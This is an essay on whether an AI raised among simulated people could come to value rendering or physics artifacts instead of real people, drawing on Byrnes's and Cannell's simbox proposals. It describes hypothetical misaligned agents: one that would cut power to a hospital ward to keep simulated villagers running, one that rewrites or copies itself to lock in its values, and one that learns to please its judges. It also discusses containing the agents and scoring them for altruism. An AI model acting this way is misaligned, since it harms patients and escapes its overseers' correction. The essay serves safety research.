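# Could an AI raised in a simulation come to value the simulator's details instead of people?

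## Raising an AI among simulated people

AI safety researchers don't yet know how to give a powerful AI a lasting concern for people. One family of proposals, modeled on human childhood, would build an AI that learns roughly as a brain does, raise it among simulated people, and trust it in the real world only after it has learned to care about them. A simulator is fast, and a disaster inside it harms no real people. But simulated people differ from real ones in many small ways, and the AI could learn to care about one of those differences instead of about people.

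Suppose an agent grows up in a simulated village, much like one in a video game, with a virtual body and a few dozen neighbours. By trial and error, it finds that carrying water to an old woman makes her smile, which a built-in circuit registers as good. When a child falls into a ditch and cries, the same circuit registers that as bad until the agent lifts the child out. After some simulated years, the agent helps villagers, and even strangers from the next valley, without prompting. Satisfied, its makers connect it to a robot in a hospital, where a real man with a broken hip calls out to it. They hope the agent will see him as the same kind of thing as the villagers, but whether it would is disputed.

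### Two subsystems

Much of the vocabulary for such an agent comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety and wrote the fifteen-part series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), which he has kept revising into 2026. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a hypothetical AI that can do the intelligent things humans do because its code uses similar principles of learning and motivation. He thinks there should be a plan in case somebody builds it, though he isn't recommending that anyone does.

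Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, starting with outputs that amount to noise and building a model of the world and a set of values for acting in it within one lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome lays down its circuits, which supply the innate drives: pain is bad, food is good when hungry, and, in a social species, some interactions with others are good or bad. It has crude senses of its own and sends training signals to the rest of the brain, but it contains no concept of debt or friendship. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar learning algorithms and end up so different largely because their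 steering signals differ.

Neuroscientists have not agreed on this picture. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes writes that connectionists such as Randall O'Reilly would accept most of it, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would strongly object to the idea that the cortex starts out blank. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine essay by another researcher, praises the synthesis. The dispute matters less for an AI, because a network that starts from random numbers learns from scratch whatever the truth about the cortex. But if human babies are born with a concept of a person, human childhood is weaker evidence about what a simulated childhood would do.

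### Reward, value and concepts

In the village agent, code written by the designers does the Steering Subsystem's job. The main part of that code is the *reward function*, which scores what happens. It might return a positive number when simple circuitry detects a smile aimed at the agent, and a negative number when it detects a cry.

The *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. Readers who know reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward) will recognise the "critic" of actor-critic methods, in which an actor proposes behaviour and a critic rates it. A standard textbook rule for training a critic is

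V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the current estimate for situation s, r is the reward that arrives, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is a discount on what comes later, and α sets the speed of learning. Say that handing over the water brings a reward of 1 and leads to nothing else of value, and that α is 0.1. The estimate for handing over the water starts at 0, moves to 0.1 after the first delivery and 0.19 after the second, and creeps towards 1. Filling the bucket earns no reward. But it leads to the handing-over, so the γV(s′) term passes some of the value back to it, and eventually the agent finds it worthwhile to set out for the well in the first place. Byrnes thinks the brain runs an odd variant of this scheme. The agent also plans ahead in its model of the world, and its rewards can depend on what it is thinking as well as on what it does. The split between built-in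 reward and learned value carries over.

An agent can only value what it has a concept of. Over thousands of encounters, the Learning Subsystem forms concepts such as "villager", "well" and "hurt", and the value function gives some of them positive or negative worth. These are the agent's *value concepts*. In Byrnes's first approximation, they acquire their worth because whatever thought is active when the reward comes gets the credit. The agent then uses these concepts to plan. When it imagines lifting a child out of a ditch, the value function rates the thought highly, so the thought persists and the agent acts on it. The value function rates the thought of walking past poorly, so another thought replaces it.

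The designers' idea of a person is not part of this loop. They wrote a rule about smiles and cries, and they are relying on the agent to be thinking of people when the rule fires.

### Instincts plus experience

Byrnes describes the hope for such an agent as being that suitable innate social instincts and suitable life experience will together produce an AGI with prosocial goals and values. He admits that this is somewhat oversimplified.

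Life experience alone won't make an AI care about people. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate homes, and some of those animals went on to injure people terribly. Byrnes points out in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, would produce random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero. Social instincts wouldn't arise as a by-product of intelligence either. As evidence, Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and fairness because they understand them, but aren't moved by them. A developer who left out the social instincts could still end up with a very capable agent.

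Nobody yet knows how to write those instincts as code. Byrnes wants researchers to reverse-engineer them from the hypothalamus and brainstem and then edit the result, with the circuits behind schadenfreude turned down and those behind compassion turned up. (He expects side effects.)

One reason to raise an AI in a simulator is speed. Suppose chips could run a brain-like algorithm a thousand times faster than a brain. Twenty years of experience would then take about a week. But if training also required thousands of hours of live conversation with human parents, those conversations would take up nearly all of the training time, and a competitor that skipped them would finish first. Byrnes tentatively suggests having the AGI learn mostly by watching videos of people. Simulated people are another way to avoid the delay, because they can run at the agent's pace.

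This makes the AI's character harder to predict. If an AGI resembled humans in every respect, its designers could predict its character from what they know of human character. Byrnes doubts that any AGI will, partly because it probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, and a childhood in the village is an extreme case of that. Its designers would need to know how instincts and experience combine, in enough detail to predict the effect of a strange childhood. Byrnes describes that knowledge as a textbook that nobody has written yet.

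### A childhood without a deployment phase

Developers train a large language model and then deploy it, and its weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) normally stay fixed while people use it. Brains, by contrast, keep learning. An adult who runs into two facts that seem to contradict each other works out a subtler view and builds on it afterwards, just as a child does. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn continually too, partly because its programmers would then have to solve the problem of learning only once.

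The village agent spends only its childhood in surroundings that its designers chose. It keeps learning afterwards in the hospital, and that experience might correct a misplaced value or wear away a good one. Byrnes starts by assuming that after long enough in the real world, the agent's childhood hardly matters, and its innate drives and the world determine what it wants. He qualifies this because an AGI may do something irreversible soon after release, or modify itself to lock in whatever it wanted when it was young.

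### Cannell's simbox

Jacob Cannell described a simulated upbringing at length in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). His "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, is a closed world for testing whether a mind of a given design grows up both intelligent and altruistic.

The simplest version is a text adventure, in which agents type commands and a language model describes what they observe. More complex versions range from something like Minecraft to photorealistic worlds, usually fantasy settings with magic in place of technology. All are survival games in which agents have to cooperate and compete. Some inhabitants are the agents being tested, and others are background characters that the simulation engine controls. Cannell estimates that a cluster of a thousand graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster if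 they share most of their memory.

Cannell's agents start with a drive for empowerment, meaning influence over their own future, rather than with kindness, because he thinks general intelligence needs some such drive to develop. To do well among others, an agent must predict their behavior, which requires modeling what they want. Simple built-in circuits then help to locate that learned model and connect it to the agent's own goals, so that by adulthood the agent is working for what others want. Cannell concedes that the timing is delicate, because an agent changed too early won't yet understand anyone, and one changed too late will already be powerful and selfish.

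The agents live and die inside the simulation, kept from the internet and from concepts such as computation. They never receive the human judges' scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. Cannell worries more about religion than about escape. An agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a selfish reason to behave well, which would spoil a test of altruism, so the writers of the simulated world must give the agents beliefs in which no god judges altruism.

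To measure altruism, the experimenters steer agents into situations where their interests diverge from those of other agents. Panels of human observers, who can see the agents' thoughts as well as their behaviour, score what the agents do, and narrow AIs learn to predict the panels' ratings so that the scoring can scale. In a final test for the most promising agents, one wins enough magical power to rule the world. It can either give up its life to revive and empower the others, or keep its power permanently at their expense. Cannell also proposes taking the other agents, including dead ones, out of the simulation at the end and asking them which winner's world they would choose to live in.

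A high score on these measures shows altruism towards other inhabitants of the simulation. Cannell says that an agent raised in a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality, and would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would have to accept one with four spatial dimensions. He offers this as reassurance that the agents won't see through the simulation, but it is also a reason to doubt that the same agents would look after real people.

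His main plan avoids some of the difficulty because it doesn't release the agent that grew up in the simbox. The simbox tests designs, and a design that passes gets one more training run outside, where the agent can meet real people while it is young. But he also allows for transfer learning to make that last run cheaper, and for moving some agents out whole when the benefit seems to justify the risk. Copying all of evolution's empathy circuits looks complicated to Cannell, so he also suggests training some early agents in a simulated world, finding the circuit that came to represent what others want, pruning it, and building it into later agents as their innate guide. That circuit would have learned only from simulated people, so a later agent could inherit a concept of a person formed in the simulation even if it had never been there itself.

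### What the simulator draws and moves

A conventional game stores the old woman at the well as data: a mesh of small triangles, a position, a pose and some materials. Many times a second, the *physics engine* advances the scene by a small step. It applies gravity and other forces and separates any shapes that overlap, often using a simple capsule in place of a character's body. The *renderer* then turns the scene into the image that the agent sees. It finds the surfaces visible from the virtual camera, and small programs called shaders compute their colours from the material, the lights and the viewing angle. Skin often has its own shader because light scatters beneath its surface. The old woman's walk probably comes from an animation loop, one cycle of steps that the game repeats. Cannell wants his engine to compute less wherever no agent is looking, and he argues that the exact physics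 hardly matters because intelligent agents learn whatever physics they meet. He may well be right about intelligence, but it is less clear that the details hardly matter for what agents come to care about, since such shortcuts can give the villagers regularities that no real person shares.

### Agents in game worlds today

Developers already train agents in game worlds and in worlds that a neural network generates. MuZero learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan moves. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, uses Gemini, the company's large language model, to follow instructions in three-dimensional video games. Genie 3, a learned world model from the same company and year, is a neural network that turns a text prompt into an explorable scene, generating each frame in response to the user's movements. It has no separate renderer or physics engine, so any quirks in how its people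 look or move are encoded in its weights and can't simply be listed. DeepMind has also tested SIMA 2 in worlds that Genie 3 generated.

These agents are not brain-like AGI. MuZero's reward comes from results in the game, and nobody has given it anything like a social instinct. SIMA 2 gets much of its competence from a language model. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that such models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, which makes them a very different kind of algorithm from the reward-driven learner he has in mind. The distinction is less sharp than it used to be, because developers now also train these models with a good deal of reinforcement learning. Even so, if SIMA 2 is gentle with a game character, that more likely reflects its instructions and the human behaviour it learned from than care it developed by living among such characters.

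## The argument that such an AI would care about the wrong thing

The village agent could fail the man in the hospital for many reasons, including one specific to a simulated upbringing. The agent may have learned to value some detail of how the simulator draws or moves people, and a real man lacks that detail. The argument that this would happen has five premises.

1. Some detail of the simulator accompanies simulated people and little else, and real people lack it.
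2. The agent's learning favours that detail over the features that simulated and real people share.
3. This affects what the agent wants as well as what it recognises.
4. A brain-like learner with social drives is open to the same mistake as the artificial networks that researchers have studied.
5. Experience in the real world doesn't correct the mistake before it does serious harm.

Suppose the villagers' skin shader gives every face a faint sheen, and nothing else in the village has it. The agent helps people thousands of times, and its rewards would be exactly the same whether they were for helping people or for helping anything with a shiny face. No amount of experience in the village can distinguish these two possibilities, so what the agent comes to value depends on how it learns.

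A toy calculation gives a feel for this. Let the agent's estimate of the value of helping someone be a weighted sum of two signals. One, of strength 1, stands for what villagers have in common with real people, such as speech, plans and pain. The other, of strength k, stands for the sheen. The usual extension of the learning rule given earlier adjusts each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. If both weights start at 0 and helping earns a reward of 1, learning stops when

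w_shared + k·w_sheen = 1, with w_sheen = k·w_shared

which makes w_shared equal to 1/(1 + k²). The man in the hospital has no sheen, so this is all the value that the agent assigns to helping him. If the two signals are equally strong, he gets half of what a villager would get. If the sheen's signal is three times as strong, he gets a tenth. In the village, both agents would have behaved perfectly.

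A real value function would be far more complicated. But the mistake can evidently come in degrees, and how much it harms the man depends on what else the agent could be doing. An agent that values recharging its battery at 0.3 will help him first if it values helping him at 0.5, but will recharge first if it values helping him at 0.1.

### If a premise is false

The argument only works if some detail of the simulator distinguishes people from other things. A detail that affects the whole scene, such as a slight blur, doesn't do this. The wells and the goats are blurred too, so the agent can't use the blur to work out which things bring reward. The agent might still be confused in a hospital where everything has sharp edges, but it would have as much trouble recognizing the beds as the patients.

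The detail could also exist and do no harm. If the agent's learning favours the features that villagers and real people share, the agent will know about the sheen much as a child knows that his grandmother wears glasses but doesn't conclude that people without them aren't people.

The sheen might instead help the agent recognise people without affecting what it wants. Someone can pick a friend out of a crowd by her red coat and still care about her when she isn't wearing it. An agent like that might at first mistake the man for hospital equipment, but help him once it heard him call out and realised he was a person. Experiments on what networks recognise therefore can't establish the argument by themselves.

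Most of the evidence that learners learn the wrong cue comes from artificial networks trained on images or simple games. A brain-like learner may differ from these networks enough that the evidence barely applies to it, perhaps because its innate drives steer it towards the right features.

Finally, if the real world corrects the agent quickly, the hospital has a clumsy porter for a few weeks. How quickly the correction must happen depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. Staff will notice a porter that ignores patients, and the harm is minor, but an agent that can copy itself or rewrite its own values could do lasting damage in an afternoon.

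The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 17 percent. They aren't independent, though, because whatever leads an agent to recognise people by the sheen probably also makes it more likely to value the sheen. The agent could also come to value one of the simulator's many other details, such as the way villagers walk or bump into things, and any one of these would be enough for the argument. Even a low probability wouldn't mean the agent was safe, because it could fail in other ways.

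### Four ways to fail the man in the hospital

From the corridor, four quite different failures look the same. The man with the broken hip calls out, and the robot rolls past.

The agent may not recognise him as a person. It learned to pick out people partly by the sheen, so it classes him as an object and responds to his calls no more than it would to a beeping monitor. Its care for people may be intact, in which case it will turn round once it works out that he is a person.

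The AI may recognise the man perfectly well and not care. If a nurse asked, it could tell her that he is about seventy, in pain, and wants somebody to come. It just doesn't place much value on the thought of going to him, because the sheen got most of the credit in the village. The five premises predict this failure, but it can have other causes. An agent that never had working social instincts would behave the same way without any simulator artifact.

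The agent may also care about simulated people as such. Suppose it knows that the villagers run on a server in the basement, and it would still cut the power to the ward to keep them running. Redrawing the villagers without the sheen wouldn't change its mind, because it is loyal to them whatever they look like. How much of a mistake this is depends on who they are. Background characters controlled by the engine may have no inner life. But the other agents in a simbox have minds of the same kind as its own, and Cannell argues in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* that their makers have obligations to them. He would at least archive those of moral worth so that somebody could revive them later. An agent would be right to care about such minds, and its only mistake would be leaving everyone else out.

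In the remaining case, the agent cares about people just as its makers hoped, but it mistakes this one for a background character in another simulation, so it thinks that nobody is hurt. Cannell remarks that an agent from a cartoon world would have no reason to accept our world as real, which is how this mistake could begin. His agents wouldn't have the concept of a simulation, but one that grew up with magic could suspect a dream or an enchantment instead. Telling it the truth about its childhood might make things worse, because it would then know that it had once mistaken a whole simulated valley for a real one.

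These failures need different remedies. Better perception would help the agent that can't tell what the man is, and good evidence might persuade the one that thinks he is unreal. Neither would change an agent that knows he is a real person but doesn't care about him.

### The exchange between Byrnes and Cannell

Two people, apparently Byrnes and Cannell, argued about part of this in the comments on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, a January 2022 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They had started from the broader question of how closely an AGI would resemble a human being. Cannell expected a close resemblance, while Byrnes thought it depended on the reward function.

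Byrnes considered what would happen if developers found a reward function roughly as evolution did, by trying out many of them in a simulation where AGIs have to get along with one another. (He thought this was a terrible method and would rather write the reward function by hand.) The search might well produce social instincts, but they could differ from ours, as those of wolves and bonobos do. Even if the search happened to produce human social instincts, he argued, the AGIs would have them towards the other AGIs in the simulation and not necessarily towards humans.

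Cannell couldn't see how this would happen. It seemed to him to require an oddly specific detector that could tell simulated humans from real ones, and an agent confident that there was only one level of simulation.

Byrnes answered that the human brain seems to have several rough, overlapping ways of registering that a person is nearby, by face, voice, smell or touch, and that human social instincts don't apply to a neatly defined set of things. People sometimes relate to an animal much as they would to a person, while other people run factory farms. He expected AGIs from such a search to have similarly messy rules for recognizing one another. If developers then used the same reward function to train an AGI around humans, it might treat them as members of its group, as outsiders, or as things that its social instincts don't cover. Byrnes had no idea which, and thought it impossible to say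 in advance.

Cannell replied that such innate detectors probably matter little for an AGI, and mattered more to ancestors with smaller brains and shorter lives. He would find it weird if an agent raised in simulations descended from modern games, with realistic humans in them, failed to recognise real humans as thinking beings. Humans, after all, see minds in animals and even in inanimate objects.

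Neither Byrnes nor Cannell stated the artifact argument in full. Byrnes described crude rules inside the reward function, which a search had fitted to other AGIs. He didn't discuss renderers, or an agent that learns to attach its care to the wrong cue. Cannell objected to a detector that separates simulated people from real ones, but the artifact argument doesn't need such a detector. An agent that values the sheen has never met a real person and may have no opinion about who is simulated. It still wouldn't care about the man in the hospital, because he lacks the sheen. The number of levels of simulation the agent believes in matters only if the problem is that it mistakes real people for simulated ones.

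Cannell's point about realism is harder to answer. The more a villager talks, plans and suffers as real people do, the more the agent can learn that also applies to real people, and it has to learn much of this just to get by in the village. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he says human brains have simple, general mechanisms for identifying other agents and helping them. People readily grow fond of animals, which suggests that these mechanisms include too many kinds of creature rather than too few. If the agent's mechanisms did the same, the man would benefit.

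However, recognising a mind doesn't guarantee caring about it, as factory farming suggests. And game developers aim for graphics that satisfy human players, so a realistic game may still contain regularities that a learner notices but no player does. Cannell also allows human helpers to enter the simulation as avatars and guide the first agents. The agents would then hear real human conversation, but from characters with the same sheen as everyone else.

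Byrnes came closer to the artifact argument later that year in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. He writes that simboxes will differ from reality in many ways, and that any difference means the same training procedure might produce aligned AGIs inside the simbox and misaligned ones outside. His main example is knowledge of computation. Keeping the agents ignorant of it makes them easier to contain, but an AGI in the real world will learn about it, and he thinks nobody can yet reason well about how the new concept would affect its motives.

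Cannell replies that people born in AD 0 and AD 2000 also grew up in very different worlds, and that this made little difference to how well humans are aligned with one another. He says any useful mechanism for aligning an AGI should be at least as robust. His comparison is decent evidence that care for others can survive new ideas and technology. It has little bearing on the sheen, because children in both periods grew up among flesh-and-blood people.

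### If only the design leaves the simulation

Cannell has a better reply. In his main plan, only the design leaves the simbox, and the new agent raised outside has never seen a simulated villager. No simulator detail marks people in this agent's experience, so it has no preference for such a detail that could distort what it wants or that later experience would need to correct.

Brain-like learners might still be prone to shortcuts, and a childhood in the real world could also lead to them. For example, an agent that grew up in one laboratory might come to care only about people who wear lanyards. But that shortcut isn't a simulator artifact, and it is easier to correct because the staff can stop wearing lanyards.

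The plan gives up much of the speed that made simulation attractive, and the delicate switch from empowerment to altruism has to happen again outside the simulation, in the new agent. Cannell describes a critical window in which simple innate circuits have to connect to the right learned circuits. If the agent's early experience differs too much from the kind the innate circuits are suited to, they can connect to the wrong thing. Engineers who got the timing right in a simulation might need different timing for a childhood in the real world.

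The design of a brain-like AI also includes its reward function, which somebody has to make work. Suppose the engineers write a smile detector with adjustable settings, try a thousand versions in simboxes, and keep the one whose agents grow up kindest. In the village, a detector that responds to how the sheen bends at the corners of the mouth can do as well as one that responds to smiles, and perhaps better if the sheen is easier to measure. The engineers can't tell the two apart from altruism scores in the simbox, because everybody there has the sheen. If they keep the sheen detector, the artifact leaves the simulation as part of the design.

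The new agent would then grow up among real people whose smiles gave it no reward. It might never come to care about them, or it might grow attached to whatever else set off the detector, such as polished dolls or video game characters. Byrnes starts by assuming that innate drives and the world outweigh childhood in the long run, which suggests that an agent with sound drives could recover from a strange childhood. Further experience would help this agent less, because its faulty reward function would keep giving it the same bad signal.

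How well Cannell's reply answers this argument depends on how much information about simulated people gets into the design. For many agents, he would let only a few bits out of the simulation, such as their scores, or none. Picking the best of a thousand designs conveys about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and that is too few to describe a sheen. So if the engineers wrote all thousand versions from what they knew of real brains and real smiles, selection could only yield a sheen detector if one of the versions already contained it by accident. Much more information about the sheen could enter the design if the engineers bred new versions from the winners over thousands of rounds, or trained the detector directly on rendered faces.

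The learned circuit that Cannell might take from a simulated agent and build into later ones lets in even more of the simulator's details. But it would only have to serve as the crude innate circuit in what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. That circuit finds the learned circuit whose activity best matches its own, and the learned one then does the skilled work. He describes a newborn's face detector as hardly more than a smiley-face detector, yet it can still tell real faces from the other things a baby sees. A borrowed circuit that relied partly on the sheen might likewise find the new agent's model of real people, if nothing else in the agent's brain matched it better. If it relied entirely on the sheen, it would find nothing or the wrong thing.

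The reply doesn't cover the agents that Cannell would move out of the simbox whole. These agents keep the values they learned there, and all five premises could still be true of them.

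## Which details could mark a person in a simulator

Whether the village contains anything like the sheen depends on how its builders make people. A *simulator artifact* is a regularity that comes from how a simulator draws or moves things and that the real world lacks. Every simulator has many, but most of them couldn't mislead the agent about people. To satisfy the first premise, an artifact has to be *person-specific*, meaning it accompanies simulated people and little else. Speech also accompanies simulated people, but it isn't an artifact, because real people such as the man in the hospital can speak too. An artifact that appears in everything the agent sees, such as the lack of camera noise, is *global*.

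Simulators easily acquire artifacts specific to people because their builders handle people separately from other objects. Unlike a wall, which can be a few flat triangles that never move, a person needs a skeleton, skin that stretches over it, a stock of movements and some way of deciding what to do next. Much of the code for these features is used only for people. *Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for training household robots that draws people with a separate copy of the renderer and gives them invisible collision shapes.

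### Artifacts that everything shares

Real cameras add a little random speckle to every picture, and a basic renderer doesn't. Like the blur considered earlier, the village's clean look can't gain value by itself, because the people and the wells both have it.

The speckle can still cause trouble when it first appears. In the earlier toy calculation, learning adjusts each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. The speckle signal has strength zero throughout the agent's childhood, so training leaves its weight at its random starting value, say −0.4. In the hospital the signal jumps to 1, and the untrained weight lowers the value of each action by 0.4. Helping a villager was worth 1 and helping a bed 0, but now helping the man is worth 0.6 and helping a bed −0.4.

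In this simple sum, the man still scores as far above the bed as a villager scored above a well. A deep network mixes its signals through many layers, so the speckle could disturb its response to people more than its response to beds, or scramble both. Even then, the agent wouldn't be pursuing something it had learned to want in the simulator.

The same artifact can appear only on people in one simulated world and on everything in another. The simulator by Xia and colleagues draws people, and optionally scenery, by Gaussian splatting, which builds a picture from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour instead of triangles. Builders can also mix the two methods. The look of the blobs would mark people if they walked through a village made of triangles, but not if the village were made of blobs too.

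### Bodies and walks

Nasser Oesterreich, Fysh and Bindemann (2025) made digital copies of 40 people's heads for a study of face perception, *Avatars versus the people*. They wrapped each scan around one standard mesh, which gave every head the same arrangement of triangles. They drew the skin with the default shader of Blender, a 3D graphics program, and turned off its reflections because the scanned skin texture already contained some. Highlights in the texture would stay on the same patch of skin when the head turned, whereas those on a real forehead would move across it. This hardly matters in the still pictures the study needed. But in a simulated village where copper pots and wet stones reflected light properly, only people would have highlights fixed to their skin.

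Builders also save effort by reusing bodies. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) stores twelve body shapes and calculates part of their geometry in advance. This makes the simulator fast, but the skin no longer changes shape with the pose as real skin does when an arm bends.

Their simulated people turn rigidly on the spot to face the next point on the route, then move forward by replaying one recorded pair of steps until they arrive. Real people never repeat a step exactly. *Virtual Community* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also loops a walking clip. Its simulator comes fairly close to the imagined village, with 35 scenes based on real cities and characters who have jobs, hobbies and circles of friends. Robots share the streets but move under their own controllers instead of replaying human clips, so an exactly repeating stride would distinguish people from robots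 there. If the village had goats that also replayed a walking clip, the stride would be a weaker clue.

Newer software can generate a different walk for each route, but this doesn't guarantee variety. *SONG* (2026), a platform for training robots to move among pedestrians, prompts its motion generator with text describing a casual, natural walk with minimal waist sway, so the whole crowd may well have the same stiff waist.

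### Collisions and routines

Simulators often detect collisions using a different shape from the body the agent sees. Puig and colleagues use the skeleton to detect collisions and the skin only for appearance. Xia and colleagues attach capsules to the bones and shorten any step by the robot that would cross one. In *SONG*, a collision occurs when more than five of the points that make up a person fall inside a small volume around the robot. Games often use similar approximations, which is why a character's sleeve can pass through a table.

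Physical contact with people in these worlds is also unrealistic. The capsules stop the robot without any exchange of force, so it can't knock a person over or hold one up. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), an environment for testing AI assistants, moves its human through prescribed poses and deliberately leaves out the physics that would let him fall. An agent could learn that people are moving things that block its path and never lose their balance. Neither would be true of the man with the broken hip, who presumably broke it in a fall.

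Behaviour can also carry artifacts. In many games, a shopkeeper repeats the same greeting word for word at every visit. Zhou and colleagues have a language model write each character a daily schedule, with a start time, an end time and a place for every activity. The walkers in the simulator by Xia and colleagues follow precomputed paths and don't react to the robot. Routine is a weak candidate for a dangerous artifact because real people have routines too. Word-for-word repetition and complete indifference to the agent are stronger candidates. Cannell's simbox would avoid much of this because many of its inhabitants would be learning agents with their own minds, but they would still need skins, skeletons and collision shapes.

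These simplifications are sensible for teaching a robot to get around a room. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a 2025 blog post, distinguishes a "digital twin", which must match reality closely because the trained agent goes on to work there, from a "vibe simulator", which only has to be good enough to test a training method before the agent is thrown away. Cannell's main plan uses the village as a vibe simulator. Releasing an agent that grew up there would mean using the village as a digital twin, though it might have been built to a much lower standard.

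### What the agent would learn about harm

Caring about people does little good without an accurate idea of what hurts them, and an AI can also learn to recognize harm by an artifact of the simulator. This would be a problem only if the artifact accompanied injuries in the simulation but was missing from real ones.

Many games store a character's health as a number, often called hit points. A sword blow might take 30 from a total of 100. The character runs and fights as well with 10 points as with 100. When the number reaches zero, the engine stops the animation and turns the body into a *ragdoll*, a chain of limp parts that drops to the floor under gravity.

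Suppose the reward function penalises the village agent whenever somebody's hit points fall, and most heavily when they reach zero. The agent can't see hit points, but it learns the signs of their loss: a weapon touches a body, the body flashes red, and eventually the body goes limp. The agent becomes careful with weapons, and its makers see it as gentle.

The man in the hospital shows none of these signs. He is awake and holds himself stiffly because moving hurts. The agent might haul him up by one arm to get him to the X-ray room quickly. This could be agonising and shift the broken bone, but the agent might not recognise the harm, because no weapon has touched him and he hasn't gone limp. It might leave him without water all day if thirst never reduced a villager's hit points. It might not mind frightening or humiliating him either.

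It would also raise false alarms. When a surgeon operates on the man's hip under general anaesthetic, a blade touches a limp body, so an agent that avoids harm as defined in the village might drag the surgeon away.

Hit points could also mislead the AI. In many games they return after a rest, so breaking somebody's leg to save a minute does little lasting harm. Losing 5 points has the same effect whether the victim has 100 left or 6, and nobody is permanently disabled.

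Some of what the agent learned would carry over. Real people also go limp when they bleed to death, and an agent that avoids stabbing villagers will probably avoid stabbing patients. If the designers also penalise cries of pain, the man's groans may protect him from the worst handling. The remaining danger is injuries that are quiet, slow or internal, which are common in hospitals.

Current robot simulators use even simpler stand-ins. Xia and colleagues represent each person as a capsule and provide two functions that researchers can use to build rewards. One gives the distance to the nearest capsule, and the other detects whether a person is blocking a step. After extra training among three walking avatars, their agent collided with people on 4.7 percent of its steps, compared with 6.7 percent for an agent trained without them. They also measured how far the agent intruded within a metre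 of anyone. Keeping that distance is polite for a delivery robot, but a nursing robot that had learned that harm means coming within a metre of someone would stay away from a man who needed lifting.

### A mind without a location

People discussing simboxes have also pointed out that the agent has no brain inside the simulated village. Its virtual body has a head, but its thinking happens on a computer outside the simulation, so no blow, fever or drink in the village can impair it. An agent that concluded that minds don't depend on bodies would be right about its own world.

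After its release, the agent can discover that its mind is a set of numbers on a particular machine. Somebody could unplug the machine, or copy or edit the numbers, and the agent might be able to edit them too. It never had that choice in the simulation, so training never shaped how it would choose. The problem is much the same as with camera noise, except that the unfamiliar thing is the agent itself.

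The discovery could also upset the agent's idea of a person. Suppose it had come to think of people as minds that nothing physical can affect. When it learns that a stroke can take away a real man's speech and a few drinks can change his mood, it might conclude that he is a mechanism and not a person. Or it might keep its old idea and fail to see that a blow to the head can also harm the mind.

Human history is somewhat reassuring. Many people have believed in a soul separate from the body, and learning about neurons doesn't seem to stop anyone from loving their children. An agent intelligent enough to be dangerous could probably revise its beliefs about minds too. But humans have always lived with drunkenness and head injuries, so their care for one another developed in a world where minds visibly depend on bodies. Designers could raise the agent in a similar world by building each mind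 out of the simulation's own matter, so that damage to the head damaged the thinking. A cruder but easier method would be to disturb an agent's network whenever its virtual head is hit.

### Worlds that a network generates

Learned video world models, such as Genie 3, have no capsules or walking loops to inspect. In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such models treat solid objects. They laid out 100 routes in scenes made with Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, and commanded six models to move into an obstacle on each route. The game engine stops the traveller or slides it along the surface. On average, the models passed through the obstacle or made it vanish on 74 percent of routes. The rate ranged from 11 percent for one model, which tended to back away despite the command, to 95 percent for another.

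Dai and colleagues suspect that the models' training videos rarely showed a blocked command. They also trained a small network on the models' internal activity, and it usually predicted a collision before the model had drawn it. Using these predictions to change the commands cut the average failure rate to 16 percent. Researchers can therefore find and reduce some artifacts of a learned world, but only if they think to look for them.

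Other tests show similarly uneven errors. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best of eight video models scored 57.76 out of 100 on 40 controlled tasks, with large differences between tasks. In *MiraBench* (2026), a test of world models for robots, the best of four models let shapes visibly run into each other in one of 15 trials, and the other three did so in more than half.

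Errors in anatomy could mark a person in a simulator, unlike walls that sometimes give way. For example, *PhyWorldBench* (2025) includes a generated yoga student on one leg with an unrealistic body. But an error that appears only sometimes predicts reward less well than a sheen that is always there. The irregularity of learned worlds therefore helps the designers, because it gives the agent less reason to rely on such errors.

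A faint regularity that nobody notices would be worse than an obvious one. *AvatarShield* (2025) trains a classifier to detect synthetic videos of people and explain its verdicts. One explanation cites hair that is too smooth and lacks natural variation. It also cites the very small error left when another network compresses and rebuilds the video, which suggests that a machine made the video. The small error is a global artifact because it belongs to the whole picture, while the smooth hair appears with people. A designer could change the hair shader in a game engine, but a learned world model has no hair shader.

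### Telling rendered people from real ones

Experiments with human viewers give some idea of how different simulated people still look from real ones. Nasser Oesterreich and colleagues made digital heads of real people and showed 50 viewers both the heads and photographs of the same people. Viewers told the two apart correctly 94.1 percent of the time when they saw them side by side, and 87.4 percent of the time when they saw one image at a time. But when they had earlier rated the faces for realism, only 28 percent mentioned without prompting that some looked computer-made. The most convincing head fooled 68 percent of the viewers, and the least convincing fooled one person.

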